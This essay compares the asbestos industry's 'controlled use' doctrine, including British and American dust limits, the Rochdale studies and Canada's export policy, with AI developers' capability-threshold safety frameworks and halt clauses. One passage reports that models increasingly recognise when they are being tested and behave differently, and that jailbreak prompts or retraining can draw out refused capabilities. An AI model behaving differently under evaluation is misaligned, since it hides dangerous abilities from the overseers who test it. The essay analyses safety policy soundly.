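# Asbestos "controlled use" and AI developers' capability thresholds compared

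## What controlled use and capability thresholds are

Asbestos is the commercial name for six fibrous minerals that resist heat and strengthen the materials they are added to. Manufacturers wove it into gloves and blankets, sprayed it on steel, put it in brake linings and mixed it with cement to make roof sheets and pipes. Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, put world consumption at about 4.7 million tons in the peak year of 1980 and still around 1.3 million in 2022, more than half of it mined in Russia. For decades the industry and allied governments have defended this trade with the doctrine of controlled use, also called "safe use" or "responsible use". Under this doctrine, companies may continue to mine, sell and use asbestos if they keep exposure below set limits.

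Since 2023, AI developers have written rules with a similar structure in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on catastrophic risk. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability (such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon) at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Development continues as long as the developer judges the safeguards adequate. Controlled use can be judged by its long record and death toll, while safety frameworks have been in practice for only a few years.

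### Asbestos, its diseases and what an exposure limit measures

The six minerals fall into two families. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only serpentine. The other five are amphiboles, of which crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown) had large commercial uses. According to *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010), chrysotile makes up 95% of all the asbestos used since 1900 and practically all of it today. The two families can occur together in the ground, since chrysotile ore can contain tremolite, an amphibole.

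People who inhale the fibres risk three main diseases: asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs; lung cancer; and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. These usually appear decades after exposure begins. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) puts deaths from exposure at work at more than 200,000 a year, over 70% of all deaths from work-related cancer. Because the diseases take so long to appear, it also takes a long time to check whether a safety rule works. LaDou and colleagues expected that if all use stopped immediately, the fall in disease would take about 20 years to show. Thirty years after Sweden's national ban, researchers reported a lower risk of mesothelioma of the chest lining among men who had started work after the ban.

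An exposure limit is the highest concentration of fibres that the rules permit in workplace air, usually given in fibres per cubic centimetre. To measure the concentration, a technician draws a known volume of air through a filter and counts the fibres on it under a microscope. The count depends on the type of microscope. Phase-contrast microscopy, the standard method for many years, misses very thin fibres and does not reliably distinguish asbestos from fibres shed by clothing. Electron microscopy does better, though results differ between laboratories. According to Järvholm and Burdorf, the European Union's new limit is 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre in member states that count thin fibres and 0.002 in those that do not.

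The limit caps the concentration of fibres in the air, but a worker's risk depends on the dose built up over years. Researchers express that dose in fibre-years, so exposure to one fibre per cubic centimetre for 40 years is 40 fibre-years. Estimating deaths from a dose requires an exposure–response curve. The curves for asbestos are poor because few employers measured dust in the early decades and because miners and textile workers with similar recorded exposures had very different disease rates. Exposure at the limit still carries risk. LaDou and colleagues cite an estimate from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health that, of every 1,000 workers exposed at the legal US limit for a working lifetime, five will die of lung cancer and two of asbestosis.

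### The argument for controlled use

In January 2013, after a committee of Pakistan's National Assembly recommended a ban, the industry's international lobby wrote to a policy institute in Islamabad. The letter, from the International Chrysotile Association (2013), and a 2010 statement by six scientists that came with it, contain the whole argument:

1. The harm came from high exposures in the past, when users were careless and also handled amphiboles.
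2. Chrysotile is far less potent than the amphiboles.
3. Modern products and simple precautions keep chrysotile dust at levels that cause no detectable disease.
4. Governments should therefore regulate chrysotile and not ban it.

The appeal to past exposures is accurate, since asbestos deaths follow exposure at work by decades. Brazil, another producer, made the same point in a trade dispute over France's ban. In the World Trade Organization (WTO) panel report, it quotes the European Commission to the effect that projections of future deaths relate to past exposures to mixed asbestos types. But the delay also works against the doctrine. Deaths from exposures in 1970 may be little evidence about present practice, but for the same reason a lack of deaths from present practice will be little evidence of its safety until another generation has passed.

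Tweedale and McCulloch, in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, trace the dispute over potency to the 1960s, when mesothelioma appeared to be more strongly linked to blue asbestos than to brown or white. The biological argument for a difference is that acid inside the lung's scavenger cells breaks chrysotile (white asbestos) into short pieces, while amphibole fibres (blue and brown) persist. In one of the studies that the International Chrysotile Association enclosed, researchers exposed rats to Brazilian chrysotile for 13 weeks and observed them for another 92 days. They saw no fibrosis at the lower of two concentrations and slight fibrosis at the higher. A Brazilian asbestos mining company paid for the work, and half a year of observation in rats is weak support for a claim about cancers that take decades to develop in people.

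Human evidence points to chrysotile being less potent than the amphiboles, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Järvholm and Burdorf write that, from the mid-1970s, the evidence grew stronger that potency varied with the type of asbestos and the type of cancer. They also cite a meta-analysis of lung cancer in which the gap between chrysotile and amphiboles became much smaller when the analysts kept only the studies with better exposure measurements. LaDou and colleagues, who were campaigning for a ban, call the idea that chrysotile is significantly less dangerous unsubstantiated. IERF (2026), in a submission to the US Environmental Protection Agency that attacks the "lumping" of all asbestos minerals together, calls chrysotile "dramatically less potent". Hardly anyone disputes that chrysotile causes cancer at some dose. The *Chrysotile Asbestos Fact Sheet* from Australia's Asbestos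 Safety and Eradication Agency says it can cause mesothelioma, and the review that the industry's letter relies on most accepts that heavy and prolonged exposure can cause lung cancer. Even if chrysotile is less potent, it can kill more people than the amphiboles if it is used in much larger quantities.

Controlled use therefore depends on controlling dust. The industry argues that chrysotile cement is dense enough to keep the fibres locked in. The six scientists wrote that at Quebec's exposure limits, and without amphiboles, chrysotile brought no "detectable" increase in risk. But a small excess of disease among a few thousand workers can exist without being detectable, so this statement is compatible with that of LaDou and colleagues that no safe threshold for mesothelioma has been found. Factory exposure limits also protect only the people in the factory. As the WHO fact sheet notes, anyone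 who trims or fits a cement sheet is potentially at risk. So is anyone who repairs or demolishes the building many years later, or clears it after an earthquake. For controlled use to work, dust has to be controlled wherever the product is handled, from the factory to demolition and clearance.

Even if we grant all this, "regulate and do not ban" follows only if the alternatives are no better. The International Chrysotile Association recognised this and argued that the risks of substitute fibres were unknown. But WHO has assessed many of these fibres and found that a good number pose a relatively low hazard and some a high one. It also points to many low-hazard materials that contain no fibres. WHO considers ending all use of asbestos the most efficient way to prevent asbestos-related diseases, and more than 50 of its member states have legislated to do so. Canada long disagreed. edie's *WTO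 upholds French asbestos ban* quotes its natural resources minister, Ralph Goodale, as saying in 2001 that the country achieved "the same health protection objectives" through controlled use.

### The logic of a safety framework

A safety framework also reduces to four steps:

1. Name a dangerous capability, and the level at which it would matter.
2. Test models for it.
3. Tie required safeguards to that level.
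4. Proceed when the safeguards are in place.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the core of a capability threshold an if-then commitment. If a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security and add controls on use and real-time monitoring.

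Developers start from a threat model, a plausible story of how a model could lead to catastrophe, and work out what the model would have to be able to do. The most common stories concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The lines between risk levels can be fine. Microsoft's framework rates a model "medium" if it gives some help towards a known weapon to someone with a doctorate in the field, and "high" if it gives meaningful help towards a known weapon to someone with an ordinary science education. Whether a model has crossed from one to the other is a matter of judgement, informed by question sets, expert probing and trials with human volunteers. A few developers prefer numerical thresholds. xAI's criterion for deploying a model has been that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. This is easy to check, but it measures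 how often the model refuses rather than what it knows.

Capability tests, like the microscope, can miss what they are meant to detect. A model that refuses a dangerous request when asked plainly may comply after some retraining or a cleverly written prompt, or may do far better with access to tools. Serious testers therefore try to draw out the most the model can do, because a weak effort makes it look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

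The required safeguards are security measures and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them gets the model's capabilities without the restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting customers, and watching for abuse.

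The practice spread at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that it and the Republic of Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company is to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The companies are to continue developing and deploying "only if they assess" that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments are voluntary, each company makes its own assessment, and companies may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

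METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. These policies change quickly. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's, but its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

Exposure limits and capability thresholds both mark where permission ends, but they measure different things. An exposure limit applies to the amount of asbestos in the air, which can be converted into expected deaths using a curve, though the curve is disputed. A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, and nobody has a curve for converting that into expected harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how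 much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require, for example, that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as the more principled of the two, but developers seldom use them. An earlier *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their potential real-world impact, which leaves the acceptable level of risk implicit in whatever the company decides to do.

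### Two answers, and four things that can stop

On one view, the two regimes work alike. In both, a producer with a strong interest in continuing states a condition under which continuing is acceptable, and the main effect is to justify expansion. This is the legitimization charge, the criticism that a safety regime serves chiefly to make continued growth look responsible. On another view, AI thresholds differ because crossing one can trigger a halt, whereas controlled use was an argument against stopping from the start.

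"Halt" covers several quite different events, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

| Halt | What stops | What can continue | Nearest equivalent in asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Building a more capable model | Use and sale of existing models | Closing a mine |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems working with the model | Training; sale of other models | Ending use in the producer's own plants |
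| Release | Making the model available to the public or to customers generally | Training and internal use | Taking a product off the market |
| Supply to a customer | One buyer's access | Everything else | Refusing a shipment to one importer |

Halting release keeps a dangerous model from the public, but someone could still steal its weights, and a model that speeds up AI research can do so inside the company without being sold. Halt clauses, the texts that say an activity will stop under a stated condition, vary accordingly. Amazon's covers only release. Meta's framework sets one level at which the company will not release a model and a higher one at which it stops development. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment safeguards and pauses further development if it cannot achieve the necessary security. For models that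 reach its thresholds for automating AI research, Google DeepMind requires a favourable safety review before release or large-scale internal use. Cutting off a single customer is the most routine of the four measures; according to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies frequently disable the accounts of users they find engaging in crime.

Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six have both, and one, Cohere's, has neither. These counts are generous, since NVIDIA's policy is among the eight only because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and it doesn't specify when that would be. So most frameworks, as written, allow thresholds to trigger halts. Only actual cases can show whether a threshold has ever made a developer stop something it wanted to do.

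Five questions apply equally well to a mine and to a model:

1. **Who set the limit?** It may be a legislature, a regulator, an industry body or the company that the limit binds. The same goes for who can change it.
2. **On what evidence?** An asbestos limit could draw on sick workers, however badly anyone had measured their exposure. An AI threshold mostly concerns a catastrophe that has not happened.
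3. **Who measured?** A count of fibres or a test of a model is worth more from someone with no stake in the result. Bengio and colleagues found outside checks on whether developers comply with their frameworks to be limited so far, with no standard external audit.
4. **What was to follow a breach?** The possibilities run from nothing, through a fine or an extra safeguard, to one of the four halts.
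5. **What stopped?** Here the answer has to name the activity, how long it stopped for, and whether the limit was the reason. A mine that closes because the price has collapsed is not an instance of controlled use working, and the same applies to a model that a developer holds back for want of computing power.

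## Dust limits in Britain and the United States

In 1898, long before anyone regulated asbestos dust, British factory inspectors described a works where nobody had made a serious attempt to keep it down. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs in 1900 and had spoken of nine dead workmates. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, nobody checked the report of nine deaths or examined the workers still at the factory.

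The inspectors' department surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and found no sign of a serious hazard, and an inquiry in 1917 found no further evidence against asbestos. An extensive investigation began only after February 1928, when a Glasgow hospital treated an asbestos worker who had severe scarring of the lungs and no tuberculosis to explain it. The Home Office sent Edward Merewether, a recently appointed medical inspector, to find out whether this man was an exception. Charles Price, an engineering inspector, later joined Merewether to study how factories could suppress the dust.

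### The survey of 1928–29

*Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined 374 of them and excluded 11 whose signs of disease might have come from earlier jobs such as quarrying or coal mining. He found definite fibrosis in 95 of the remaining 363, or 26%. The rate rose steeply with time in the industry.

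| Years employed | Examined | With fibrosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether had sought out long-serving workers, so the overall rate of 26% was too high for the industry as a whole. In the factories for which he had full numbers, 62% of the workers had less than five years' service. After adjusting for this, he estimated the rate at slightly under one in eight overall, and slightly under one in three among workers with at least five years' service. But all except one of the people he examined were at work at the time, so he missed those who had become too ill to keep working. He heard of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints, but tracing them would have taken a much longer inquiry.

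The survey compared the dustiness of different jobs but gave no figure for a safe amount of dust. The inspectors took about 50 air samples and expressed the dustiness of each process relative to spinning, which they set at 1. Weaving dry cloth without local extraction scored 1.95, and opening and shovelling raw fibre scored 2.34. Spinners had much less fibrosis than the other groups. Their rate became high only from about the fifteenth year, when it approached the rate that workers in the dustier jobs had reached after about five years.

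Merewether concluded that factories had to bring dust below the level in the spinning rooms to keep asbestosis from developing fully within a working lifetime. If they did, he expected the disease to decline greatly after about ten years and to disappear almost entirely as dust control improved. He saw no sign that any of the three main fibres (white, blue or brown) scarred the lungs more than the others. He was studying fibrosis, and solid evidence on cancer came a generation later.

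### The 1931 regulations

Officials took the findings to the manufacturers first. *Too little, too late* (Bartrip, 1998) reconstructs the negotiations from government, company and union files. A committee of two engineering inspectors and three company representatives spent the second half of 1930 working out methods of dust control. They chose flyer spinning (a way of making yarn), done without extraction in a room with good general conditions, as the dividing line between processes that needed extraction and those that did not. They called this the "dust datum".

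That was a weaker standard than Merewether's. He had found fibrosis among spinners and wanted dust kept below the level they worked in, whereas the committee thought decent spinning conditions needed no further dust control. A well-kept spinning room may have been cleaner than the ones he sampled, but nobody had shown that people could work in one for 30 years and stay well.

The Trades Union Congress saw the proposals only after the manufacturers had agreed to them. In July 1931 its delegates asked for the rules to apply to all textile processes, including flyer spinning, and for compulsory extraction in ship refitting. Officials refused the first request as unnecessary and certain to annoy employers, and the second as impractical. They conceded on overalls and impermeable sacks. The manufacturers did not get everything they wanted either, but they won a concession that let young people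 already working in certain dusty processes stay in them.

The regulations took effect in March 1932 and set no numerical limit. They required employers to enclose or ventilate the listed processes, or to provide breathing apparatus. The UK Supreme Court's *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* (2014) quotes the list: crushing, opening and mixing asbestos; textile manufacture; making insulation slabs and mattresses; dry sawing and grinding during manufacture; and cleaning out the dust chambers. Mixing, mattress repair and dry sawing were exempt if a workplace did them only occasionally, nobody spent more than eight hours a week on them, and none of the other listed processes took place there. The regulations did not cover work on board ships, where insulators handled asbestos in confined spaces.

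The McDonald case shows how such gaps could matter. Percy McDonald visited Battersea power station between 1954 and 1959 to collect ash, about twice a month at first. He sometimes wandered into the boiler house, where other men mixed asbestos paste and sawed insulation. The trial judge found that his exposure was no greater than the levels people at the time thought unlikely to pose any real risk. Doctors diagnosed mesothelioma in 2012, and he died in 2014. Lawyers for the power station's successor company argued that the 1931 rules covered only the asbestos industry itself, citing a 1967 Factory Inspectorate report that suggested lagging fell outside them. Lord Kerr rejected the argument, but British judges were still debating whom the rules protected more than 80 years after the Home Office wrote them.

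Bartrip defends the people who made the regulations. He argues that manufacturers, inspectors and unions all sincerely believed extraction would solve the problem, and that critics are judging them with hindsight. His strongest evidence is the view of Thomas Legge, the unions' medical adviser, who had earlier resigned from the inspectorate because the government would not ban lead paint. Legge was therefore willing to support banning a material, but he thought these rules were a great advance and knew of no suitable substitute for asbestos. In *Rejoinder*, part of a later exchange with his critics, Bartrip concedes that in hindsight the rules covered too few processes and people and that their dust standards were not strict enough.

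He also argues that the regulations worked. The inspectorate recorded 18 deaths from asbestosis in 1957, double the figure for 1931, while the tonnage of imported fibre kept in the country had grown more than sevenfold. Deaths therefore fell relative to the size of the industry. This comparison makes the regulations look more effective than it should, because most people who died of asbestosis in 1957 had started breathing the dust many years earlier, when the industry was much smaller. It also leaves out cancer. There is better evidence that dust levels fell. Merewether wrote to the chairman of Turner & Newall, the largest British asbestos company, in 1942 that deaths after very short exposure no longer occurred, and in 1955 a group of pathologists described the workers' exposure as "enormously reduced". Since Merewether's own survey had shown that less dust meant later and milder fibrosis,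 it is reasonable to conclude that the rules prevented or delayed a good deal of disease.

### The American limit of 1938

*Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the first published descriptions of asbestos disease in the United States to 1918, and says that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon afterwards. The first numerical limit came from a US Public Health Service survey of textile mills in North Carolina, which Dreessen and colleagues published in 1938 as *A Study of Asbestosis in the Asbestos Textile Industry*. They examined 541 workers and measured dust by bubbling air through a liquid and counting all the particles they caught, whether or not these were fibres. They found clear cases of asbestosis only among people who worked in more than 5 million particles per cubic foot of air, and tentatively proposed that figure as the limit.

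These mills were a poor place to look for a slow disease, because few of the workers had spent even ten years in the trade and employers had dismissed about 150 others before the survey. In Merewether's sample, the rates were highest among people with 15 years or more. If workers with so few years of exposure show no disease at a given dust limit, the disease may simply take longer to appear at that level.

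The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private professional association whose recommended limits many countries copy, nevertheless adopted the tentative proposal of 5 million particles per cubic foot in 1946 and kept it for more than 20 years. This limit can be converted to fibres only roughly, because most of the particles were not asbestos fibres. *Banning Asbestos in New Zealand, 1936–2016, an 80-Year Long Saga* describes a New Zealand government survey of 1969–70 that equated 2 million particles per cubic foot with 12 fibres per cubic centimetre. At that rate, the American limit allowed 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. The New Zealand officials, who marked their report confidential, judged that 71 of the 108 workers they tested were working at unacceptable levels even by the 12-fibre limit.

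### Two fibres per cubic centimetre

By the time Britain adopted its own numerical dust limit, asbestosis was no longer the only disease of concern. Tweedale and Hansen (1998) write in *Protecting the Workers* that by the 1940s the leading firms and some doctors knew of an unusual rise in lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers. In 1953 Turner & Newall asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths at its textile factory in Rochdale, Lancashire. He found an increased risk of lung cancer and published the finding in 1955 against the company's wishes.

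The historian Geoffrey Tweedale later studied the company's papers, which had come out in litigation. In *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (2007), he wrote that Doll amended his drafts, possibly under company pressure, to suggest that the dust controls after 1931 had removed the cancer hazard. Ten years after those drafts, Doll and the company's researchers reported that the special dangers of the work might have gone, but that they could not yet say so with confidence. The company preferred the first part of that statement, but the caution was warranted, because by 1961 only 198 men in the study had worked at the factory for 20 years or more, and the researchers had not traced everyone. Some mesotheliomas at Rochdale were also missing from the published studies, as a company physician, Hilton Lewinsohn, told the American asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff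 in 1971.

The British Occupational Hygiene Society published its standard for chrysotile in 1968. Tweedale describes the society as an unofficial, self-appointed body made up mostly of industry physicians and scientists. The society based the standard on data supplied by the Rochdale factory, whose owner had the most to lose from a strict limit.

Järvholm and Burdorf give the arithmetic. The society accepted that 1% of workers might develop fibrosis. From the Rochdale data it estimated that the dose which would produce this result was 100 fibre-years. Spread over a working life of 50 years, that comes to

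100 fibre-years ÷ 50 years = 2 fibres per cubic centimetre.

At two fibres per cubic centimetre of air, a worker who breathes about ten cubic metres in a shift inhales about 20 million fibres a day. This figure excludes fibres shorter than five microns. Frank (2020), in *Global use of asbestos*, explains that technicians traditionally ignored these because of the limits of the light microscope, and that nobody had shown them to be harmless.

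The limit depended on two choices made before the division. The first was to accept a 1% risk, a judgement about how much disease other people should bear in exchange for jobs and products. The statistician Julian Peto, who later took over much of the Rochdale research, told the company in 1979 that he had always thought risks of 1% or 2% "quite acceptable". The trade unions and some doctors disagreed. The second choice was to work from asbestosis alone. The society did not estimate how many workers would die of cancer at 2 fibres, although Doll had found an excess of lung cancer in the same factory 13 years earlier.

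The British government adopted the figure in its Asbestos Regulations of 1969, and other countries followed. Sweden set a limit of 2 fibres in 1974 and cut it to 1 in 1978. Critics said from the start that the limit would protect workers only against asbestosis, and a 1970 review called urgently for safer limits. Meanwhile, world asbestos production had risen from a few thousand tons in 1900 to over 3 million in 1968, according to *Biologic Effects of Atmospheric Pollutants*, an American scientific report of the period.

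### The same factory, ten years later

Turner & Newall asked Doll to resume his work in 1972, and Peto joined him two years later. They soon found more deaths than expected from lung cancer and respiratory disease among people who had started at Rochdale after 1933, when the new controls were fully in place, so the controls had not eliminated the hazard. Peto also came to think that chrysotile could cause mesothelioma, since cases had appeared in a factory that used almost no other type of asbestos.

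The researchers had promised the company that they would publish nothing without its approval. The arrangement broke down after Peto presented early results at an American conference in 1976 and the *Sunday Times* reported them. Doll put out a statement denying that his department had cast doubt on the British standard, and apologised to the company. In 1977 Peto gave evidence to a government inquiry, the Simpson Committee, and sent the company a draft of a paper for the *Lancet*. Its managers asked him to remove a passage on how chrysotile moves to the lining of the lung, where mesothelioma usually starts, or to call the idea speculative. He kept the passage but accepted some of their other changes.

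They also pressed him on how dusty the factory had been. The company maintained that average levels in some jobs had been as high as 26 fibres per cubic centimetre even in 1972. Peto thought the average after 1931 had never exceeded 15. Higher past levels helped the company's case because of how the exposure–response curve was calculated. If the dead workers had breathed twice as much dust, each fibre was half as dangerous, and a limit of 2 fibres looked that much safer. There were no reliable measurements from before the 1960s to settle the argument. An earlier published study of the factory had given levels that never rose above 8, far below those in company papers that came out later. If the society's committee had also relied on figures that were too low, its mistake made chrysotile look more dangerous per fibre than it was. The standard was still too lenient, because the researchers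 had followed too few people for too short a time and the society had left cancer out.

Tweedale thinks Peto's 1978 paper discredited the 2-fibre standard, but too quietly. Peto called the standard "wildly wrong" in a private letter, and later regretted making his published criticisms "far too obliquely". In 1979, Berry and colleagues, including Lewinsohn, found that the standard did not meet its own aim. They estimated from Rochdale workers that the limit would have to be between 0.3 and 1.1 fibres to hold early signs of asbestosis to 1% over 40 years. They defined the disease more broadly than certified asbestosis, which explains part of the difference from the 2-fibre standard.

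Britain's standard was based on company data and allowed production to continue. Disease among the people who worked under it later showed that the limit was too high. Because asbestos disease takes so long to appear, that evidence could hardly have arrived sooner. A regulator who understood this in 1968 would have wanted a wide margin of safety, but the society's calculation had none.

### What a legal limit still permits

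In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has set the legal limit since 1971. It began with 12 fibres per cubic centimetre and cut this to 5 that same year. The limit then fell to 2 in 1976, 0.2 in 1986 and 0.1 in 1994. Unlike the British society, OSHA estimated the cancer deaths at each level. Its estimates, published in the Federal Register with the 1994 rule, are for people who work at the limit for 45 years.

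| Limit (fibres per cubic centimetre) | In force | Extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1976–1986 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 1986–1994 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | from 1994 | 3.4 |

If an employer with 1,000 workers keeps the air at exactly 2 fibres, each worker accumulates 90 fibre-years over 45 years, slightly less than the 100 that the British society had accepted. By OSHA's estimate, 64 of them die of cancers caused by asbestos, even though the employer has broken no limit. The British calculation had predicted about ten cases of fibrosis and did not cover cancer. At 0.1 fibres, the same employer can expect three or four cancer deaths, again without breaking a limit.

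These estimates come from a model, and industry scientists dispute them. OSHA extrapolated from deaths among heavily exposed workers and assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so its figures fall almost in proportion to the limit. It also used one curve for all types of asbestos, so the estimates may be too high for chrysotile. Few people work for 45 years at exactly the legal limit, and OSHA estimated 2.3 deaths per 1,000 for 20 years at 0.1 fibres. However, OSHA's figures leave out deaths from asbestosis, and LaDou and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, of five lung cancer deaths at the present limit.

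The table also contains the best argument for exposure limits. If OSHA's estimates are roughly right and employers keep dust within the limit, the cut from 2 fibres to 0.1 prevents about 95% of the cancer deaths among people who work at the limit. This gain is harder to observe directly. For example, mesothelioma fell among younger Swedish men after both a ban and stricter dust control, and nobody can separate the effects of the two.

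OSHA acknowledged in 1994 that a significant risk remained at its limit of 0.1. It said that 0.1 was about the lowest level employers could measure reliably.

The ACGIH took longer to reach the same figure. It recommended a limit of 2 fibres for chrysotile until 1 November 1997, when it adopted 0.1 for all types of asbestos. For organisations that followed its guidance, this meant a twentyfold cut in the chrysotile limit. In *Chrysotile*, a review for Canada's natural resources ministry, Perron and Morel-à-l'Huissier complained that the ACGIH had made the change despite evidence that chrysotile carried less risk than other fibres. Canada had a direct interest because its policy of "responsible use" abroad relied on customers complying with their own national rules, many of which were looser than the new ACGIH limit.

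France had planned a similar convergence. A 1996 decree, which officials had discussed with the asbestos industry, set limits of 0.3 fibres for chrysotile and 0.1 for amphiboles, with the chrysotile limit due to fall to 0.1 in 1998. The government banned most asbestos products before that reduction took effect.

### The limit that came with a stop

Of the dust limits in this history, Britain's limit for crocidolite (blue asbestos) came closest to halting the use of a material. By the late 1960s mesothelioma had become a public issue, and the many cases around the South African mines had made crocidolite the chief suspect. When Britain introduced its 2-fibre limit for chrysotile and amosite, it set the limit for crocidolite at 0.2 fibres. British manufacturers stopped importing crocidolite at about the same time.

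The limit was probably not the only reason British industry gave up crocidolite. Tweedale and McCulloch write that the industry had voluntarily stopped importing it by 1969, before the new regulations came into force in May 1970. Manufacturers already had a strong commercial reason to drop a fibre that the press associated with a fatal cancer. In 1968 Turner & Newall was reassuring a worried customer that its products contained white asbestos, which nobody had implicated in the same way. But the companies knew that stricter rules were coming, and Tweedale and McCulloch consider those rules part of the reason they stopped. Crocidolite remained legal, but the controls it now required made it uneconomic.

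The limit probably both helped to cause the stop and made it permanent, because companies that might otherwise have gone back to crocidolite would have had to spend money to do so. It could have this effect because giving up crocidolite cost the companies little. They could still sell chrysotile and amosite, which made up most of their business, under a limit ten times looser.

Only British imports of crocidolite (blue asbestos) stopped, and not completely. The world's only amosite mine, at Penge in South Africa, produced ore that contained both amosite (brown asbestos) and crocidolite, so British factories that used amosite unintentionally went on using some crocidolite. South Africa continued to mine crocidolite until early 1997. Britain did not ban it by law until 1986, some 17 years after the British industry had given it up.

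British law now identified crocidolite as the most dangerous fibre, which helped the chrysotile industry by implying that the other types were less dangerous. In the early 1970s the industry's North American lobby planned to "start to tell the chrysotile story and discredit other fibers", but the Quebec mining companies privately accepted that the three types were "in the same boat". At the Simpson inquiry the British industry argued that it could go on using chrysotile and amosite within certain thresholds. The government accepted that chrysotile rarely caused mesothelioma and that policy should reflect this.

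The distinction between crocidolite and chrysotile was also useful to Turner & Newall in the Rochdale research. When mesothelioma first made news in the early 1960s, the company's Rochdale subsidiary blamed crocidolite and denied using any. After Peto began to link the factory's mesotheliomas to chrysotile, the company found evidence that it had used small quantities of crocidolite up to the 1960s.

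## Canada's responsible-use policy for exported asbestos

A dust limit in Quebec protected the people who mined and milled Canadian asbestos, but most of the people who later handled it lived elsewhere. In 2004, according to the natural resources ministry's review for that year, Canada exported more than 95% of its fibre, mostly to countries that were still building water mains, sewers and cheap housing. In the mid-1990s, Canadian producers and some of their competitors had signed a policy that aimed to limit sales to customers who obeyed their own country's asbestos rules or had promised in writing to do so. On paper, this was a halt clause under which the signatories would stop supplying a customer who did neither.

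### The Asbestos Institute

The Canadian government took up controlled use in the early 1980s, when sales to the United States, the industry's main market, were falling and lawsuits against asbestos companies were multiplying. In 1984 the governments of Canada and Quebec, the mining companies and the unions set up the Montreal-based Asbestos Institute, which became the Chrysotile Institute about 20 years later.

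The Chrysotile Institute (2012) stated that its original purpose was to protect workers' health and promote safe and controlled use. Ruff (2017), a campaigner against the industry, says in *How Canada Changed from Exporting Asbestos to Banning Asbestos* that the purpose was to create new markets in developing countries. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Clouds Of Toxic Dust Blow Through The WTO* includes a "concerted effort to defend" and promote asbestos among the institute's founding aims. These accounts are compatible, because Western customers were leaving over asbestos-related diseases and anyone looking for new customers had to persuade them that the diseases were avoidable.

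British unions had asked in 1931 for wider dust controls than the manufacturers wanted, but in Quebec the unions were partners in the industry's institute. Clément Godbout, a former president of the province's largest labour federation, later led it. Some miners were also part-owners through a workers' cooperative, which by 1996 held 30% of the company that ran the Jeffrey mine, in the town of Asbestos. None of the institute's founders had much to gain from learning that customers abroad could not handle the fibre safely.

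### Convention 162

The Institute could point to an international treaty in its support. On 24 June 1986 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention 162 on safety in the use of asbestos. Canada summarised the treaty during its trade dispute over France's ban, and the summary appears in the panel report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2000). The Convention prohibits two things outright: crocidolite (blue asbestos), including products that contain it, and the spraying of any type of asbestos. It allows other uses under regulation. Among other duties, a country that ratifies it has to:

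- set exposure limits and make employers reduce exposure as far as is reasonably practicable;
- ensure that employers measure dust and monitor their workers' exposure at intervals;
- inspect workplaces and penalise breaches;
- provide free medical examinations for people who work or have worked with asbestos;
- require labels, training and qualified contractors for demolition.

Under the Convention, each country sets its own exposure limit. A government could ratify it whether it allowed 2 fibres per cubic centimetre or 0.1. Countries that did not ratify it took on none of these duties.

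The International Chrysotile Association, an industry group, says its mandate to promote "safe and responsible use" derives from the Convention. Canada was right that the text emphasises control more than prohibition. But the Convention also provides for replacing asbestos with less harmful materials where workers' health requires it and the technology allows, and for total or partial prohibition in certain work processes. A government that wanted to phase out chrysotile could therefore also cite the Convention.

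### How much safer chrysotile is

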